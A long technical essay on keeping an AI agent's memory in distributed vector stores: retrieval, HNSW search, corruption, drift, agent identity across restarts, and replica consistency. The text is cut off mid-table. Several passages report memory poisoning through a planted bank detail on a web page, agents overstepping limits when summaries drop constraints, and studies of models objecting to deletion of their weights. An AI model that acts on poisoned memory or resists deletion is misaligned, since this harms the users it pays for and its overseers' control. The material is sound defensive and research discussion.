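# Keeping an AI agent's memory across restarts in distributed vector stores: what carries over and how stored memory is damaged

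## How an AI agent's memory is kept in a vector store

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model reads some text, writes either an answer or a request to use a tool (a web search, a file editor, a command line), reads the tool's result and continues until the job ends. The model keeps no record of the loop, so developers who want an agent to resume its work after a restart have to store its memory somewhere else. One common place is a vector store, a database that finds records by closeness of meaning. Large vector stores divide their records among several machines, which adds the usual problems of distributed databases to those specific to language models.

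### What a restart erases

A language model produces text from its weights and its context window. The weights are numbers set during training. They hold general knowledge and do not change between sessions. The context window is the text the model can read at one time, and it holds everything particular to the current job: the user's instructions, file contents, tool output, and the plan and the reasons for it. A restart ends the agent's process and starts a new one with the same weights and an empty window. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) calls such a model stateless because it processes each interaction independently. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, every session starts with a fresh window, and knowledge carries over only through files that the agent loads.

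An agent that has lost its memory tends to make confident errors. In an example from Stanford CS145's *Case Study*, a chapter of a database course, a programmer and Claude Code build an authentication module on Monday. On Tuesday, the programmer asks for an extension in a new session, and the agent calls a function that has a plausible name but doesn't exist. A bigger context window would only postpone the problem. Claude's holds roughly 200,000 to 1,000,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), while a mid-sized code base and a few weeks of discussion can run to tens of millions. A restart also empties the window, whatever its size.

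In *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish internal memory, stored in a model's weights, hidden states and caches, from external memory, stored in text records, vector indexes and structured databases. External memory is the practical choice because an agent may need to remember something it learned a minute ago, and developers cannot update a model's weights quickly, as Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*.

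### The life of one memory entry

Mem0, a memory layer that developers put between an application and a model, follows the usual steps for storing a memory. When a user writes "I prefer aisle seats", the application passes the message to Mem0, which looks up related entries to avoid storing the same fact twice. A language model then extracts what seems worth keeping and rewrites it as "User prefers aisle seats". A separate neural network, the embedding model, turns that sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for texts with similar meanings. According to Mem0, the text and its metadata (the user, the application, the session) go into a relational database, which is the source of truth, and the embedding goes into a vector database.

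Weeks later, after any number of restarts, the same user asks the agent to book a flight. The application sends the request to Mem0 as a query, the embedding model converts it into an embedding too, and the vector database returns the entries with the closest embeddings. The application picks from these and adds their text to the context window before the model's next turn. The model receives only the text, in this case a sentence about aisle seats, alongside everything else in the window, and cannot independently check where it came from.

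The restarted agent therefore benefits from a memory only if some query's embedding is close to the memory's. It also gets the extracted sentence instead of the conversation. By default Mem0 does not keep the transcript, so any nuance the extracting model left out is never stored.

"Close" usually means cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. For a query q and an entry v,

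cos(q, v) = (q · v) / (|q| |v|)

where q · v is the sum of the products of matching numbers and |q| is the length of q, the square root of the sum of its squares. The value is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Real embeddings are long; Ganesh S (2026), in *FluctlightDB*, which describes a database built for agent memory, used lists of 384 and 768 numbers. Three are enough to see the arithmetic. Let the query "Which seat should I book on this flight?" have the embedding (1, 2, 2), whose length is 3, and let the store hold these entries:

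| Entry | Embedding | Length | q · v | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User prefers aisle seats | (2, 2, 1) | 3 | 8 | 8/9 = 0.89 |
| User flies to Lisbon in May | (6, 2, 3) | 7 | 16 | 16/21 = 0.76 |
| Project decision: use Postgres | (2, 1, −2) | 3 | 0 | 0 |

If the application requests the two best entries, the store returns the seat preference and then the Lisbon trip. Ranking by the plain product q · v would instead put Lisbon first, because its embedding is long, and ranking by straight-line distance would put the Postgres decision ahead of Lisbon. The three measures give the same ranking only when all embeddings have the same length, so many systems scale every embedding to length one.

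### Searching without looking at everything

Comparing a query with every entry takes time proportional to the number of entries. This hardly matters for a few thousand entries, but stores with millions use an index, a structure that lets them search only a small fraction of the entries. As a result, the search sometimes misses the closest matches.

*Efficient and robust approximate nearest neighbor search* (Malkov and Yashunin, 2016) introduced a standard index, the Hierarchical Navigable Small World graph, or HNSW. It links each entry to some of its near neighbours and arranges the links in layers. Each entry appears in every layer from the bottom up to a randomly chosen top layer. Counting the bottom layer as 0, the top layer's number is the whole-number part of −ln(u) × m, where u is a random number between 0 and 1 and m is a setting. With m at 0.5, about 14% of entries reach layer 1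 and about 2% reach layer 2. The upper layers have fewer entries, so their links are longer.

A search starts at a fixed entry in the top layer and repeatedly moves to the neighbour closest to the query until no neighbour is closer than the current entry. It then drops a layer and continues from the entry it reached. In the bottom layer, it keeps a list of the best candidates and stops when the nearest unexamined candidate is farther from the query than the farthest entry on the list. Malkov and Yashunin designed the layers so that the work per search grows with the logarithm of the number of entries.

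In this simplified example, each embedding is a single number. The bottom layer holds 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 90, each linked to the next. The middle layer holds 10, 40, 70 and 90, and the top layer holds 10 and 70. A query for the three entries closest to 58 should return 60, 50 and 70. The search starts at 10 in the top layer and moves to 70. In the middle layer, neither 40 nor 90 is closer to 58 than 70 is. In the bottom layer, the search finds 60 and 80 next to 70, then 50 next to 60. It drops 80 from its list of three and returns the right answer. If the link between 50 and 60 is removed, the search still reaches 60 and 80 but has no path to 50, so it returns 60, 70 and 80.

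Index recall is the share of the truly closest entries that the search returns. It is 3/3 in the intact graph and 2/3 in the broken one. A longer candidate list raises index recall but slows the search, and it would not help in this example because no path leads from 70 to 50. To make such gaps rarer, Malkov and Yashunin link a new entry to a candidate only if the candidate is closer to the new entry than to any neighbour the new entry already has. This spreads the links in different directions and keeps separate clusters connected.

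When a vector search misses a stored entry, the failure is hard to notice because the entry is still intact on disk, but the agent behaves as if it had never written it. Adding a second search method does not always help. Mem0 explains in its upgrade guide that keyword and entity matches only raise the rank of entries that the vector search has already found.

Perfect index recall would not guarantee a useful memory either, since it measures agreement with an exact search, and the closest entries may not hold the answer. Ganesh S measured how much of the evidence for each question was retrieved on LoCoMo, a benchmark of very long conversations. Retrieving 5 results per question found 72.6% of the evidence, and retrieving 150 found 96.8%. An agent with little room in its context window can fit fewer results, so the share it retrieves will be closer to the lower figure.

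When one machine is not enough, a vector store splits its entries into shards, each on its own machine with its own index. It also keeps replicas, which are full copies of a shard, on other machines in case one fails. Replicas can differ for a while after a write. Widely used stores such as Qdrant and Milvus assign entries to shards by hashing their identifiers, as *COMPASS* (2026) describes. This scatters related memories, so a query generally has to go to every shard before the store merges the results. Speed alone seldom justifies distributing one agent's memory. In *Exploring Distributed Vector Databases Performance on HPC Platforms* (2025), Ockerman, Chia and colleagues ran Qdrant with up to 32 workers on a supercomputer and found little gain in query time until the data reached about 30 gigabytes, or some three million entries at the size of their embeddings. By comparison, Ganesh S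 needed 8,422 entries for ten long conversations. The better reasons to distribute are surviving the loss of a machine and serving many agents at once.

### Three ways for stored memory to go wrong

Dash and colleagues define an agent's memory as a triple (S, W, R). S is the store. The write function W takes the agent's current context and produces a change to the store, and the retrieval function R takes a query and returns some of the stored entries. The definition does not depend on the technology, so S can be a text file or a cluster of vector databases. Hu and colleagues divide writing into formation, which turns new experience into candidate memories, and evolution, which merges, corrects and discards existing ones. Separating these parts makes it easier to identify what has gone wrong when a memory is damaged.

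**Corruption** is accidental damage to S. For example, if an agent's process dies while recording that a database has moved to a new host, it can leave half a record. FluctlightDB's test suite simulates this by killing the process mid-write. FluctlightDB appends each change to a log before applying it. On reopening, it replays the log and skips an incomplete last record, so the store is readable but the newest memory may be missing. If text and embeddings are stored in separate databases, as in Mem0, a crash between the two writes could also leave an entry that vector search can't find.

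**Memory poisoning** introduces false information when the agent writes to memory, even though the store itself works correctly. For example, an agent researching suppliers reads a web page on which somebody has planted a wrong bank detail that looks like ordinary business information. The agent's standing instructions tell it to save relevant facts, so it saves this one. In a later session, retrieval returns the entry and the agent treats it as its own knowledge. Dash and colleagues stress that a poisoned memory needs only one successful write, whereas a hostile instruction in a single conversation must be present each time it is to work.

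**Drift** also comes through W, but it happens without an attacker, when the agent rewrites its own entries. For example, "prefers aisle seats on long flights" becomes "prefers aisle seats" in one summary and "always wants the aisle" in the next. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes drift mainly to repeated lossy summarising, and proposes measuring it at time T as the distance between the embeddings of the current memory and a reference record of what is true. This measure is convenient to compute but crude, because dropping a condition can reverse a decision while hardly changing the embedding. Few agents have a reference record to compare with.

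The distinction matters in practice because the same check does not catch all three. A checksum, a short code computed from the data, reveals a torn or altered record, but it does not detect poisoned or drifted entries because the store holds exactly what the write function gave it.

### Why similarity may not be enough

Retrieval can also fail when no entry is damaged. *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (Orogat, 2026) gives the example of a website project with a deadline of March 15. A week later the deadline moves to April 20, and the agent adds the new date as a separate entry. A search for the deadline may still return March 15, because cosine similarity doesn't account for time and the old entry can be closer to the question.

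Similarity search doesn't account for trust or permission either. Ganesh S argues that a close match can be an unverified rumour, while the right answer can have an embedding far from the question's and be connected to it only because the agent learned both in the same episode. *MRMS* (2026), a proposed memory design, adds that similarity cannot decide who is allowed to see an entry. It filters entries by permission first, then searches by meaning among those that pass. It also keeps a graph whose links mark one claim as supporting, contradicting or replacing another, so that an outdated entry cannot be retrieved just because it is a close match.

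The alternatives to a vector store each make a different question easy.

A **text file** is the simplest way to store memory. People can read and correct it, and the agent can load it at every start without searching. In *IFCMemoryBench* (2026), which tests agent memory on building data, agents with vector or graph memory have to call a search tool, while the agent with file memory already has the file in its prompt. This helps after a restart, because an agent with no sign that it has forgotten something has no reason to search. But the file takes up space in the prompt. Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its memory index, whichever comes first, and leaves the detail in other files that the agent must choose to open. Anthropic also describes these files as context, which the model may follow imperfectly.

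A **relational database** keeps entries in tables with exact fields. A typical query, according to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), is to find all failures involving one service in the last seven days. A vector store cannot answer this from embeddings alone. Someone has to design the tables beforehand. A **graph** stores entities and the named relations between them. It suits questions that involve several relations, such as who leads the team that owns a failing service. It needs constant upkeep because a wrong link produces wrong results for every query that uses it.

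*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore recommends starting with a relational database and keyword search. It suggests adding a vector index if queries keep failing because they use different words from the entries, and a graph if they keep failing because connections between entries are missing. Every extra index needs its own updates, access rules and deletions, which is a sound reason to add one only when needed. However, the author acknowledges that the evidence does not show that relational storage is best for all workloads.

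The argument for the richer designs is clearer than how much they improve results. Orogat compares five kinds of database and several kinds of memory system and finds none that keeps entries by relevance, updates dependent facts, fades old ones gradually and learns from use. However, Orogat calls the impossibility arguments behind this finding structural claims, not theorems. In Ganesh S's own tests, adding keyword search to vector search made no difference on LoCoMo at 50 results (about 90% either way). The tests also included 50 cases in which a verified source contradicted an unverified one. FluctlightDB, which was built to weigh trust, ranked the right entry first every time when each case had its own store, but in only 18% of cases when they all shared one.

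Mem0 now only adds entries, although Orogat describes it as overwriting those that conflict. The current version keeps old and new facts side by side and relies on ranking to bring up the current one. Mem0 reports that its LoCoMo score rose from 71.4 to 91.6 with the new release. Because the release changed both extraction and retrieval, the gain does not show that adding without correcting is harmless. Leaving old facts in place makes errors like the deadline problem more likely.

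### What agents use in 2026

Coding agents have mostly not used vectors for memory. For *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven coding agents, in versions from July 2026, and found that none used embeddings as its main way of finding memories. Memory products built for chat and general assistants rely on embeddings far more.

| System | Where it keeps memory | How entries reach the agent |
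|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Markdown (plain text) files per project | Index file at every start, other files on demand |
| Codex CLI | SQLite, a small relational database, then files under version control | Insertion into new sessions, with ranking by use |
| Gemini CLI | Markdown files | Context files; the user approves proposed additions |
| Hermes | Two Markdown files of at most 2,200 and 1,375 characters; SQLite for past conversations | Files at start, then keyword search; embeddings only in optional plugins |
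| OpenClaw | Transcript files, with an optional vector extension | A helper agent that recalls memories before each reply |
| Claude-Mem | SQLite, with an optional vector index | Overview at start, then search |
| Mem0 | Relational and vector databases | Vector search, with keywords and entities adjusting the rank |
| MemOS | Tree | Keyword and vector search |
| Zep | Graph | Keyword, vector and graph search |

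The rows for Claude-Mem, an add-on for Claude Code, come from *MemDev-Bench* (2026), and those for MemOS and Zep come from *H-Mem* (2026). These systems change quickly. In April, *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) listed OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, among the agents that keep nothing from one task to the next. By July, Barbaste and colleagues found that it instructed the model to write lasting facts into a file.

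*Memorix* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason for the split. Similarity search suits chat, where each question can call for a different memory. A coding agent works for weeks in one project, where most tasks need the same material, and a fresh search for each task can miss some of it. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 19 records of past work linked to 48 related tasks. MemOS delivered 79% of the shared memory to every related task at the first attempt, OpenViking, another memory system, 63% and Mem0 58%. They also tested their own rival design, which selects the files in advance. It solved 64.6% of coding tasks, against 59.6% for the best system that searches at the moment of use. An agent with no memory solved 44.4%, so on these tasks having a memory made more difference than how the memories were selected.

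An agent that keeps its memory in local files loses access to it when it restarts on a different server, unless somebody copies the files. For example, the notes Claude Code writes for itself stay on the machine where it wrote them and are not shared with other machines or cloud environments. An agent that keeps its memory in a networked vector store can reconnect to it from another server. Mem0's open-source version works with 15 vector stores, including Qdrant, so a developer can move an agent's memory from a laptop to a cluster largely by changing the configuration.

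## Deciding what must carry over for the agent to count as the same

Moving an agent's memory to another server transfers only part of the agent. A running agent also depends on a model, a prompt that sets its role, a half-finished plan, a list of open jobs and permission to use certain accounts. A vector store suits some of these better than others. How much has to survive a restart depends on what people mean by "the same agent".

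### What makes up a running agent

In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) sort the state that an agent reads and changes into four stores. The working context is the prompt, plus a cache of intermediate results on the server that runs the model. The session history is the full transcript of one run, stored outside the prompt. The environment is whatever the agent acts on, such as files or web pages. Persistent memory keeps records from one run to the next. Approvals and the audit log belong in a separate store that the agent cannot modify, because the agent can change its environment and memory, and a rollback cuts the session history short.

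Research has concentrated on the agent's memory. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents with lasting state. Of these, 269 deal with retrieving that state, but only 72 with authority, meaning what entitles a stored item to influence an action.

| Part | Where it sits | Can a vector store hold it? | What the agent loses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
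| Model weights | Servers of the model's provider or the agent's operator | No | Language, general knowledge and skills |
| Persona prompt | A file or setting that the program loads at every start | Yes, but a similarity search may not return it | Role, values and manner |
| Stored memory | Vector store, database or files | Yes | Past events, facts and preferences |
| Current context | The prompt and the server's cache | Only the text that the agent saves from it | The plan, the reasons for it and the latest tool results |
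| Unfinished tasks | A task list, best in a database with exact fields | Descriptions, yes; but listing every open task takes an exact filter | Which steps it has finished and which are due |
| Permissions | A store that the agent cannot modify | It should not, if the agent can write to it | The right to act, and the limits on that right |

Unfinished tasks need more care than memories because circumstances can change while the agent is down. Ding and colleagues describe agents that resume a task somebody has already completed or cancelled. An agent can also repeat its own work. After a restart it may word a payment request slightly differently, so the bank's system treats it as new and pays twice. To prevent this, the program has to record what the agent has already done in the outside world and reuse the recorded result instead of repeating the action.

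An agent's permissions should sometimes change when it is restored. If the owner withdrew a permission on Tuesday, a snapshot from Monday still contains it. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a runtime that rechecks every permission when it starts a copy of an agent from a snapshot, and removes any that have expired or been revoked.

### What to search for and what to load every time

Similarity search suits past episodes, which developers typically keep as summaries in a vector store, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). An agent whose database migration has failed searches with words like "migration" and "timeout", which probably also appear in its notes on the last failure. *AI Meets Brain* (2025) notes that similarity search relies on the assumption that a memory is relevant when its meaning is similar to the query's.

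Standing commitments often break that assumption. In an example from *Locomo-Plus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a user mentions preparing for an important exam and wanting few distractions, then much later asks whether to start a new television series. Li and colleagues built a test from such cases, leaving out those where the later question was worded like the earlier remark. Mem0 scored 57% on ordinary factual questions and 16% on these. Search was only part of the problem, because GPT-4o's score also fell, from 63% to 21%, even though it had the whole conversation in its context window.

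*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test with 1,265 tasks. In one, a passenger puts a cello in a taxi's trunk and later tells the assistant "I've arrived", which should prompt a reminder about the cello. In three of the five task categories, the earlier detail and the later message had no content words in common in more than 94% of pairs. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 responded correctly with three kinds of memory. The last column covers cases where the user had already dealt with the risk and the assistant should have kept quiet.

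| What GPT-4.1 could see | All tasks | Reminder due | No reminder due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar past turns | 51.6% | 48.4% | 62.6% |
| Whole conversation | 60.0% | 55.0% | 76.8% |
| Key facts always in the prompt, plus search | 62.3% | 64.6% | 54.7% |

When key facts were kept in the prompt, the model gave more of the reminders that were due, but also more false alarms. A rule that is always in the prompt therefore needs a way to end. A stronger model, GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort, gave 95% of the due reminders when it had the whole conversation. Models like this can often make the connection themselves if the rule is in the context window.

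A rule can be in the context window and still have no effect. *RAG in a Trenchcoat* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested rules that a user had mentioned once in passing, such as a limit on how often anyone may call a public web service. The user then asked for a new service without mentioning the rule. BRIDGE, a memory system that searches by keyword and embedding, retrieved the passage containing the rule in all 20 cases, but the model applied the rule in only 35% of them. Retrieval was easy because each history had ten sessions and BRIDGE returns up to ten blocks of text. In a large, sharded store, the search could also miss the passage. In a separate run, an extra model call copied standing instructions from the retrieved notes into a labelled block at the top of the context, and the pass rate rose from 52.6% to 94.7%. When the extra call produced a general summary instead, the pass rate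 fell to 40.0%.

An agent can also lose rules before they are stored. When a session outgrows the context window, many agents replace older text with a summary, a step called compaction, and may later save their memories from that summary. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) explains that prohibitions are easy to lose because a summary of what the agent has done and what remains can seem complete without them. In its experiments, agents overstepped their limits 87% of the time when the summary left out the constraints, and never when it kept them. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) tested several summarising methods on real coding sessions, and none kept more than 28.6% of the users' side constraints.

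*Governance Decay* (2026) proposes pinning, in which the program exempts rules from compaction and reinserts them word for word after every summary. Agents with pinned rules completed 99% of the actions that the rules allowed, compared with 90% when the policy was only in the context. Pinning does not help when an attacker poses as the operator and announces a new rule in the conversation, because the model cannot reliably tell the attacker from the operator.

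The practical answer is to keep two kinds of memory, one that always loads and one that is retrieved separately. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) describes Ada, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet with unchanged weights. Ada's program loads an identity card with eleven values into every session and retrieves session memories separately. The part that always loads has to stay short. A vector store can hold it if the program fetches it by exact label at each start, not by similarity. If the shard that holds this part is unreachable, it is safer for the agent not to start.

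### An invoice from a supplier the agent must not pay

Suppose that in March a finance manager finds charges for missing deliveries on an invoice from Halden Freight and tells the agent, "Never pay this supplier." The agent's process restarts overnight. In June, an invoice for "pallet transport, second quarter" arrives from HF Logistics, the same company under a new name.

The way an agent words a memory can make it unusable after a restart. Suppose the agent saves a rule about "this supplier" while reading a March invoice. After the restart, the invoice is no longer in the context window, so the agent can't tell which supplier the rule covers. The entry needs the company's name and, better still, its number in the accounts system.

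The search can miss an entry even when the entry is complete. The application searches with the text of the new invoice and takes the five closest entries. Notes on pallet prices and the quarterly transport budget rank high, while the rule, which mentions neither, ranks ninth, so the agent pays without seeing it. Taking ten entries would have included the rule this time, but it could rank twentieth for another invoice.

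If the rule is loaded at every start, the agent doesn't have to search for it. The agent reads "Never pay Halden Freight, supplier 4471" before it opens the invoice. It still has to recognize that HF Logistics is the same company, which it can do only if the invoice or the accounts system shows the supplier number or another shared detail, such as the bank account. It may also overlook the rule, as the model in the BRIDGE tests often did.

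A ban this important therefore belongs in the agent's permissions as well. The payment tool can check the supplier number and refuse to pay supplier 4471 unless the manager approves, whatever the agent remembers. The written rule is still useful because it lets the agent explain the refusal. The rule should also record who gave it and who may lift it. Otherwise the agent may keep refusing payments after the manager has settled the dispute.

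### Three meanings of "the same agent"

The manager in this example cares whether the agent functions as before. Menon (2026), in *Persistent Identity in AI Agents*, the paper behind the open-source memory system soul.py, defines this through the probabilities of an agent's responses. Let P(r|x) be the probability of response r to input x before a change, and Q(r|x) the probability after it. Continuity holds if

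D(P‖Q) = Σ P(r|x) ln(P(r|x) / Q(r|x)) < ε

where the sum runs over the possible responses and ε is a tolerance that Menon leaves open. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when the two distributions match. If the agent refused the supplier's invoices 95% of the time before the restart and 90% after it, D is about 0.02. If it now refuses only half of them, D is about 0.49.

Under this definition, a useful new memory counts against continuity because it changes the agent's responses. It makes more sense to compare the restarted agent's behavior with how the agent would have behaved at the same moment without the restart. Researchers can approach this comparison by transplanting memories or swapping models.

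Whether users see the agent as the same one is a separate question. Ru (2026), in *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships*, proposes that users judge this from three kinds of information: how they recognise the agent (its voice or body), what it is usually like, and what it is to them, including their shared past. These carry unequal weight, so an agent could keep nearly all its data and still seem like a stranger because it has lost one shared memory. The theory is about robots and other embodied agents, and nobody has yet tested it as a whole. It suggests that a developer who deletes old entries because tasks rarely use them could remove the ones that matter most to the user.

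Asking whether the restarted agent is the same individual means asking whether there is one agent or two. An exact copy could function identically and convince every user yet still be a second agent.

### Memory, continuity and copies

John Locke tied personal identity to memory in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*. On the usual reading, someone today is the same person as someone in the past if they can remember that person's experiences as their own. Menon notes that this view corresponds directly to current agent memory systems.

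Thomas Reid objected to Locke's test in 1785 with the story of an officer. As a boy, the officer was flogged for robbing an orchard. As a young man, he captured an enemy flag and still remembered the flogging. As an old general, he remembered capturing the flag but had forgotten the flogging. By Locke's test, the general is the young officer and the young officer is the boy, so the general must be the boy. But the general does not remember being the boy, so by the same test he is not the boy. An agent that prunes its memory can end up in the same position if in June it remembers January and in December it remembers June but not January.

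In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit calls two stages of a life psychologically connected if direct links such as memories, intentions or character traits join them, and continuous if a chain of strongly connected stages runs between them. An agent in December is therefore continuous with the agent in January if both are strongly connected to the agent in June. Because intentions count as links, a commitment that the agent still keeps can help join two stages.

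Identity is harder to decide when an agent is copied. Suppose an operator restores one snapshot on two servers. Both agents remember the same past and have an equal claim to be the original. If each were the same agent as the original, they would also be the same agent as each other, yet one may pay an invoice that the other rejects. Parfit concluded that psychological continuity amounts to identity only when it does not branch. He also concluded that what matters in survival is psychological connection rather than identity, and both copies have that connection to the original.

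The operator still has to decide which copy may use an approval for a single payment. Agent libOS gives the new copy its own process identity, discards pending actions and removes permissions that allow only a limited number of uses. These rules determine which copy may act, but not which is the original. They also don't solve the technical problem of two copies writing to one store.

Jonathan Birch doubts that a language model has enough psychological connection for any individual to last even through one conversation, because he thinks only the transcript and the similarity of the weights link one step of processing to the next. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) reply in *Where is the Mind?* that the model also carries forward a large amount of internal information about the earlier text. By their count, Llama 3 70B draws on 64,000 such connections (8 attention heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier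 positions) when it predicts what follows the first hundred tokens. This reply is much weaker for an agent that restarts from a vector store, because the restart clears those connections and the new process rebuilds them only for the few sentences it retrieves.

### Where an agent's identity might lie

Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026), in *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, give memory the central place but require more than a full store. Their "functional self" has four components that work together to guide behaviour:

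- self-attribution, by which the agent treats some contents as its own ("I did this")
- autobiographical memory
- a self-model and beliefs
- goals and evaluations

An agent's memory is mainly in external storage and the context. Its self-model, beliefs and goals can be there or in the weights. Self-attribution depends on how the model uses what it reads, so both the weights and the program's design affect it.

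Two agents are the same functional self to the degree that these contents, and their effects on the agents' decisions, are similar now. A new agent with the old persona prompt and none of the memories is only a similar character. An agent that has kept its store but no longer uses it isn't the same self either. A move to a different model preserves the self if the new model uses the memories as the old one did. Two copies from one snapshot begin as the same self and gradually become different ones. Yoshizawa and Kanai say they don't yet know how to measure this similarity.

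Causal history does not count separately in their account, so an agent that starts with a fictional past holds that past as its own. A planted entry likewise becomes part of the self once it guides the agent's decisions, which is an awkward result for a damaged memory. *The Situated Identity Test* (2026) requires more. Its example is Mara, an agent that plays its part convincingly and answers questions from its stored biography, and the test is whether those answers come from a recorded history or from improvisation. On that view, identity depends on where the memories came from, so records of their source are essential.

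Others identify the agent by its persona and weights. Beckmann and Butlin consider a "model-persona" view, which treats all conversations in which one model takes on the same persona as belonging to the same mind. On this view, a restart would make no difference as long as the model and persona stayed the same. But two companies whose agents shared both would have the same agent, even if only one company had forbidden payments to Halden Freight. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) avoids this result by separating character from its bearer, so different bearers can have the same character and a bearer can remain the same when its character changes.

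An agent can also lose its persona while keeping its memories. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) investigates an agent on Claude Opus 4.5 that stopped answering as its persona, Paul. The paper sums up the incident as "The persona evaporates; the memory of having been the persona remains." In follow-up experiments, some replies kept the persona and described Opus as the machinery underneath, while others said "I'm Claude".

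Training can change what an agent says it is, so asking it does not settle what must carry over for it to count as the same agent. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained models to identify with their weights, with a single running instance, or with their weights together with their tools and memory. In four of the five models, the version trained to identify with its weights, tools and memory objected less often to the deletion of its weights than the version trained to identify with its weights alone.

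### The soul.py argument from amnesia

Menon spreads an agent's identity over several separable stores. soul.py keeps personality, values and style in one file, SOUL.md, and a log of interactions in another, MEMORY.md. Since version 1.0 it has also stored the log's entries in the vector database Qdrant, so that only the relevant ones enter the context. Menon proposes four more files, for procedures, the importance of memories, relationships and a check on identity, but has not built them. Each file is an "identity anchor", and an agent has resilience of degree k if its identity survives the loss of any k − 1 anchors. Menon gives ordinary agents a degree of 1 and soul.py a degree of 2.

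Menon's argument for this design starts with Jimmie G., a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. Jimmie had severe Korsakoff's syndrome, could not form new memories and believed it was still 1945. Yet he responded to music, took part in religious services and carried out tasks he had learned. Menon infers that human identity has several anchors (memory of events, skills, emotions, bodily habits and relationships) and that the others compensate when one fails. Menon argues that current agents should have several anchors too, because they keep their identity in a single store and lose all of it if that store fails.

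The claim about current agents is too strong. An agent with an empty store is already close to Jimmie's condition, because it still has its weights, which supply language, skills and much of its manner, and it usually has a persona prompt in a separate file.

The comparison also assumes that the anchors fail independently. There is good evidence that they are partly independent in people. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could not form lasting memories of events, but he got better from day to day at drawing while watching his hand in a mirror, without remembering that he had practised. Six text files are much less independent when they sit in one folder and one model reads and writes them through one context window. Deleting the folder removes them all, and a single hostile web page could lead the agent to alter several. Replicas on other machines protect against the deletion of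 one copy, but they also reproduce the hostile change. Menon acknowledges that nobody has tested whether the anchors are independent.

Menon's formula for partial failure depends on the same assumption. If an anchor with weight w disappears, the remaining continuity is at least 1 − w − Σδ, where each δ is the damage to another anchor that relied on it. For example, if the memory log has a weight of 0.5 and losing it does a total of 0.1 damage to other anchors, at least 0.4 remains. These numbers are invented, and Menon has not measured the weights or the damage.

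Even if the anchors were independent, one could not replace the contents of another. Separate files limit the damage, which is a good reason to keep a short, stable statement of values apart from a log that changes every day, but they do not restore what the agent has lost. Jimmie retained much of his character, but he could not have kept a promise he had made that morning. Similarly, an agent with its SOUL.md intact and its MEMORY.md empty might be as polite and careful as before, but it would pay Halden Freight.

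## Writing, copying and reloading memory across machines

An agent can also break a promise that it did store, if it restarts and reads a replica that never received the promise. Suppose a support agent may refund customers up to €100 and records this permission in its memory. A manager then withdraws the permission, and the agent changes the entry to "refunds need the manager's approval". Two seconds later, the agent's process crashes. A supervisor program starts a new process, which reads the old entry from an outdated replica and resumes issuing refunds without approval. The permission itself belongs in a separate store that the agent can't modify, but such a store usually has replicas too, and they can be out of date in the same way.

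### From the log to the replicas

A vector store can protect a change by first writing it to a log that it can replay after a crash. FluctlightDB also uses this method, called write-ahead logging. Writing to the log takes much less work than writing full pages of data, as interdb.jp's *Write Ahead Logging (WAL)* explains for the PostgreSQL database. Vector stores need a log because they hold some of their newest data in working memory. Weaviate, a vector database, therefore logs each operation on its stored objects and on its HNSW index. A log on the same machine survives a crash of the process but not the loss of the disk. Zilliz's *Woodpecker Docs* describe a log that writes to cloud object storage instead, for use with Zilliz's Milvus database.

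The store then saves the text, embedding and metadata as one unit, so that a crash leaves either the whole new version or the whole old one. Xvec's *Storage and recovery* shows how a small vector store can do this. Xvec writes the new files in full before replacing a file called CURRENT, which identifies the version to read. If the machine crashes before the replacement, CURRENT still identifies the old version, and recovery ignores the unfinished one.

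The change also has to reach the other machines. Qdrant's *Consistency Guarantees* and Weaviate's *Consistency* both describe sending each write to all working replicas, whatever the settings. The settings determine how many replicas must acknowledge the write before the store confirms it. A crash can still erase the change until that confirmation arrives, so the agent should wait for it before telling the manager "understood, no more refunds".

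Even a confirmed entry can take a moment to show up in searches. Qdrant indexes changes in the background, so its faster indexed-only search mode could temporarily leave out the newest entries.

### Why two replicas out of three are enough

Let N be the number of replicas of a shard, W the number that must acknowledge a write, and R the number that a read consults. A read always includes at least one replica with the latest confirmed write if

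R + W > N

The W replicas that acknowledged the write and the R replicas that the read consulted share at least R + W − N members, because two groups with no overlap would need R + W replicas and there are only N.

A store has three replicas, A, B and C, with W = R = 2. A and B acknowledge the withdrawal, the store confirms it, and the agent crashes before C gets the change. Any two replicas the new process reads will include A or B, so at least one has the withdrawal. If the other is C, the store receives two different texts and needs a timestamp or version number to pick the newer one.

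With W = R = 1, the store confirms the withdrawal as soon as replica A has it, and the new process reads only one replica. If that replica is chosen at random, the process gets the old permission two times out of three until B and C catch up. If A's disk fails before the change reaches B or C, the withdrawal is lost, and no read setting can recover it.

The stricter setting reduces availability. With W = R = 2, the store keeps working when one replica is down but cannot serve reads or writes when two are down. With W = R = 1, one live replica is enough. W = 3 and R = 1 also satisfies the rule and makes reads fast, but a single unreachable replica blocks every write.

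### What Qdrant, Weaviate and Milvus promise

Qdrant and Weaviate count replicas, while Milvus, according to Zilliz's *Consistency Level*, uses timestamps.

| Database | Default | Stricter options | Main gap for a restarted agent |
|---|---|---|---|
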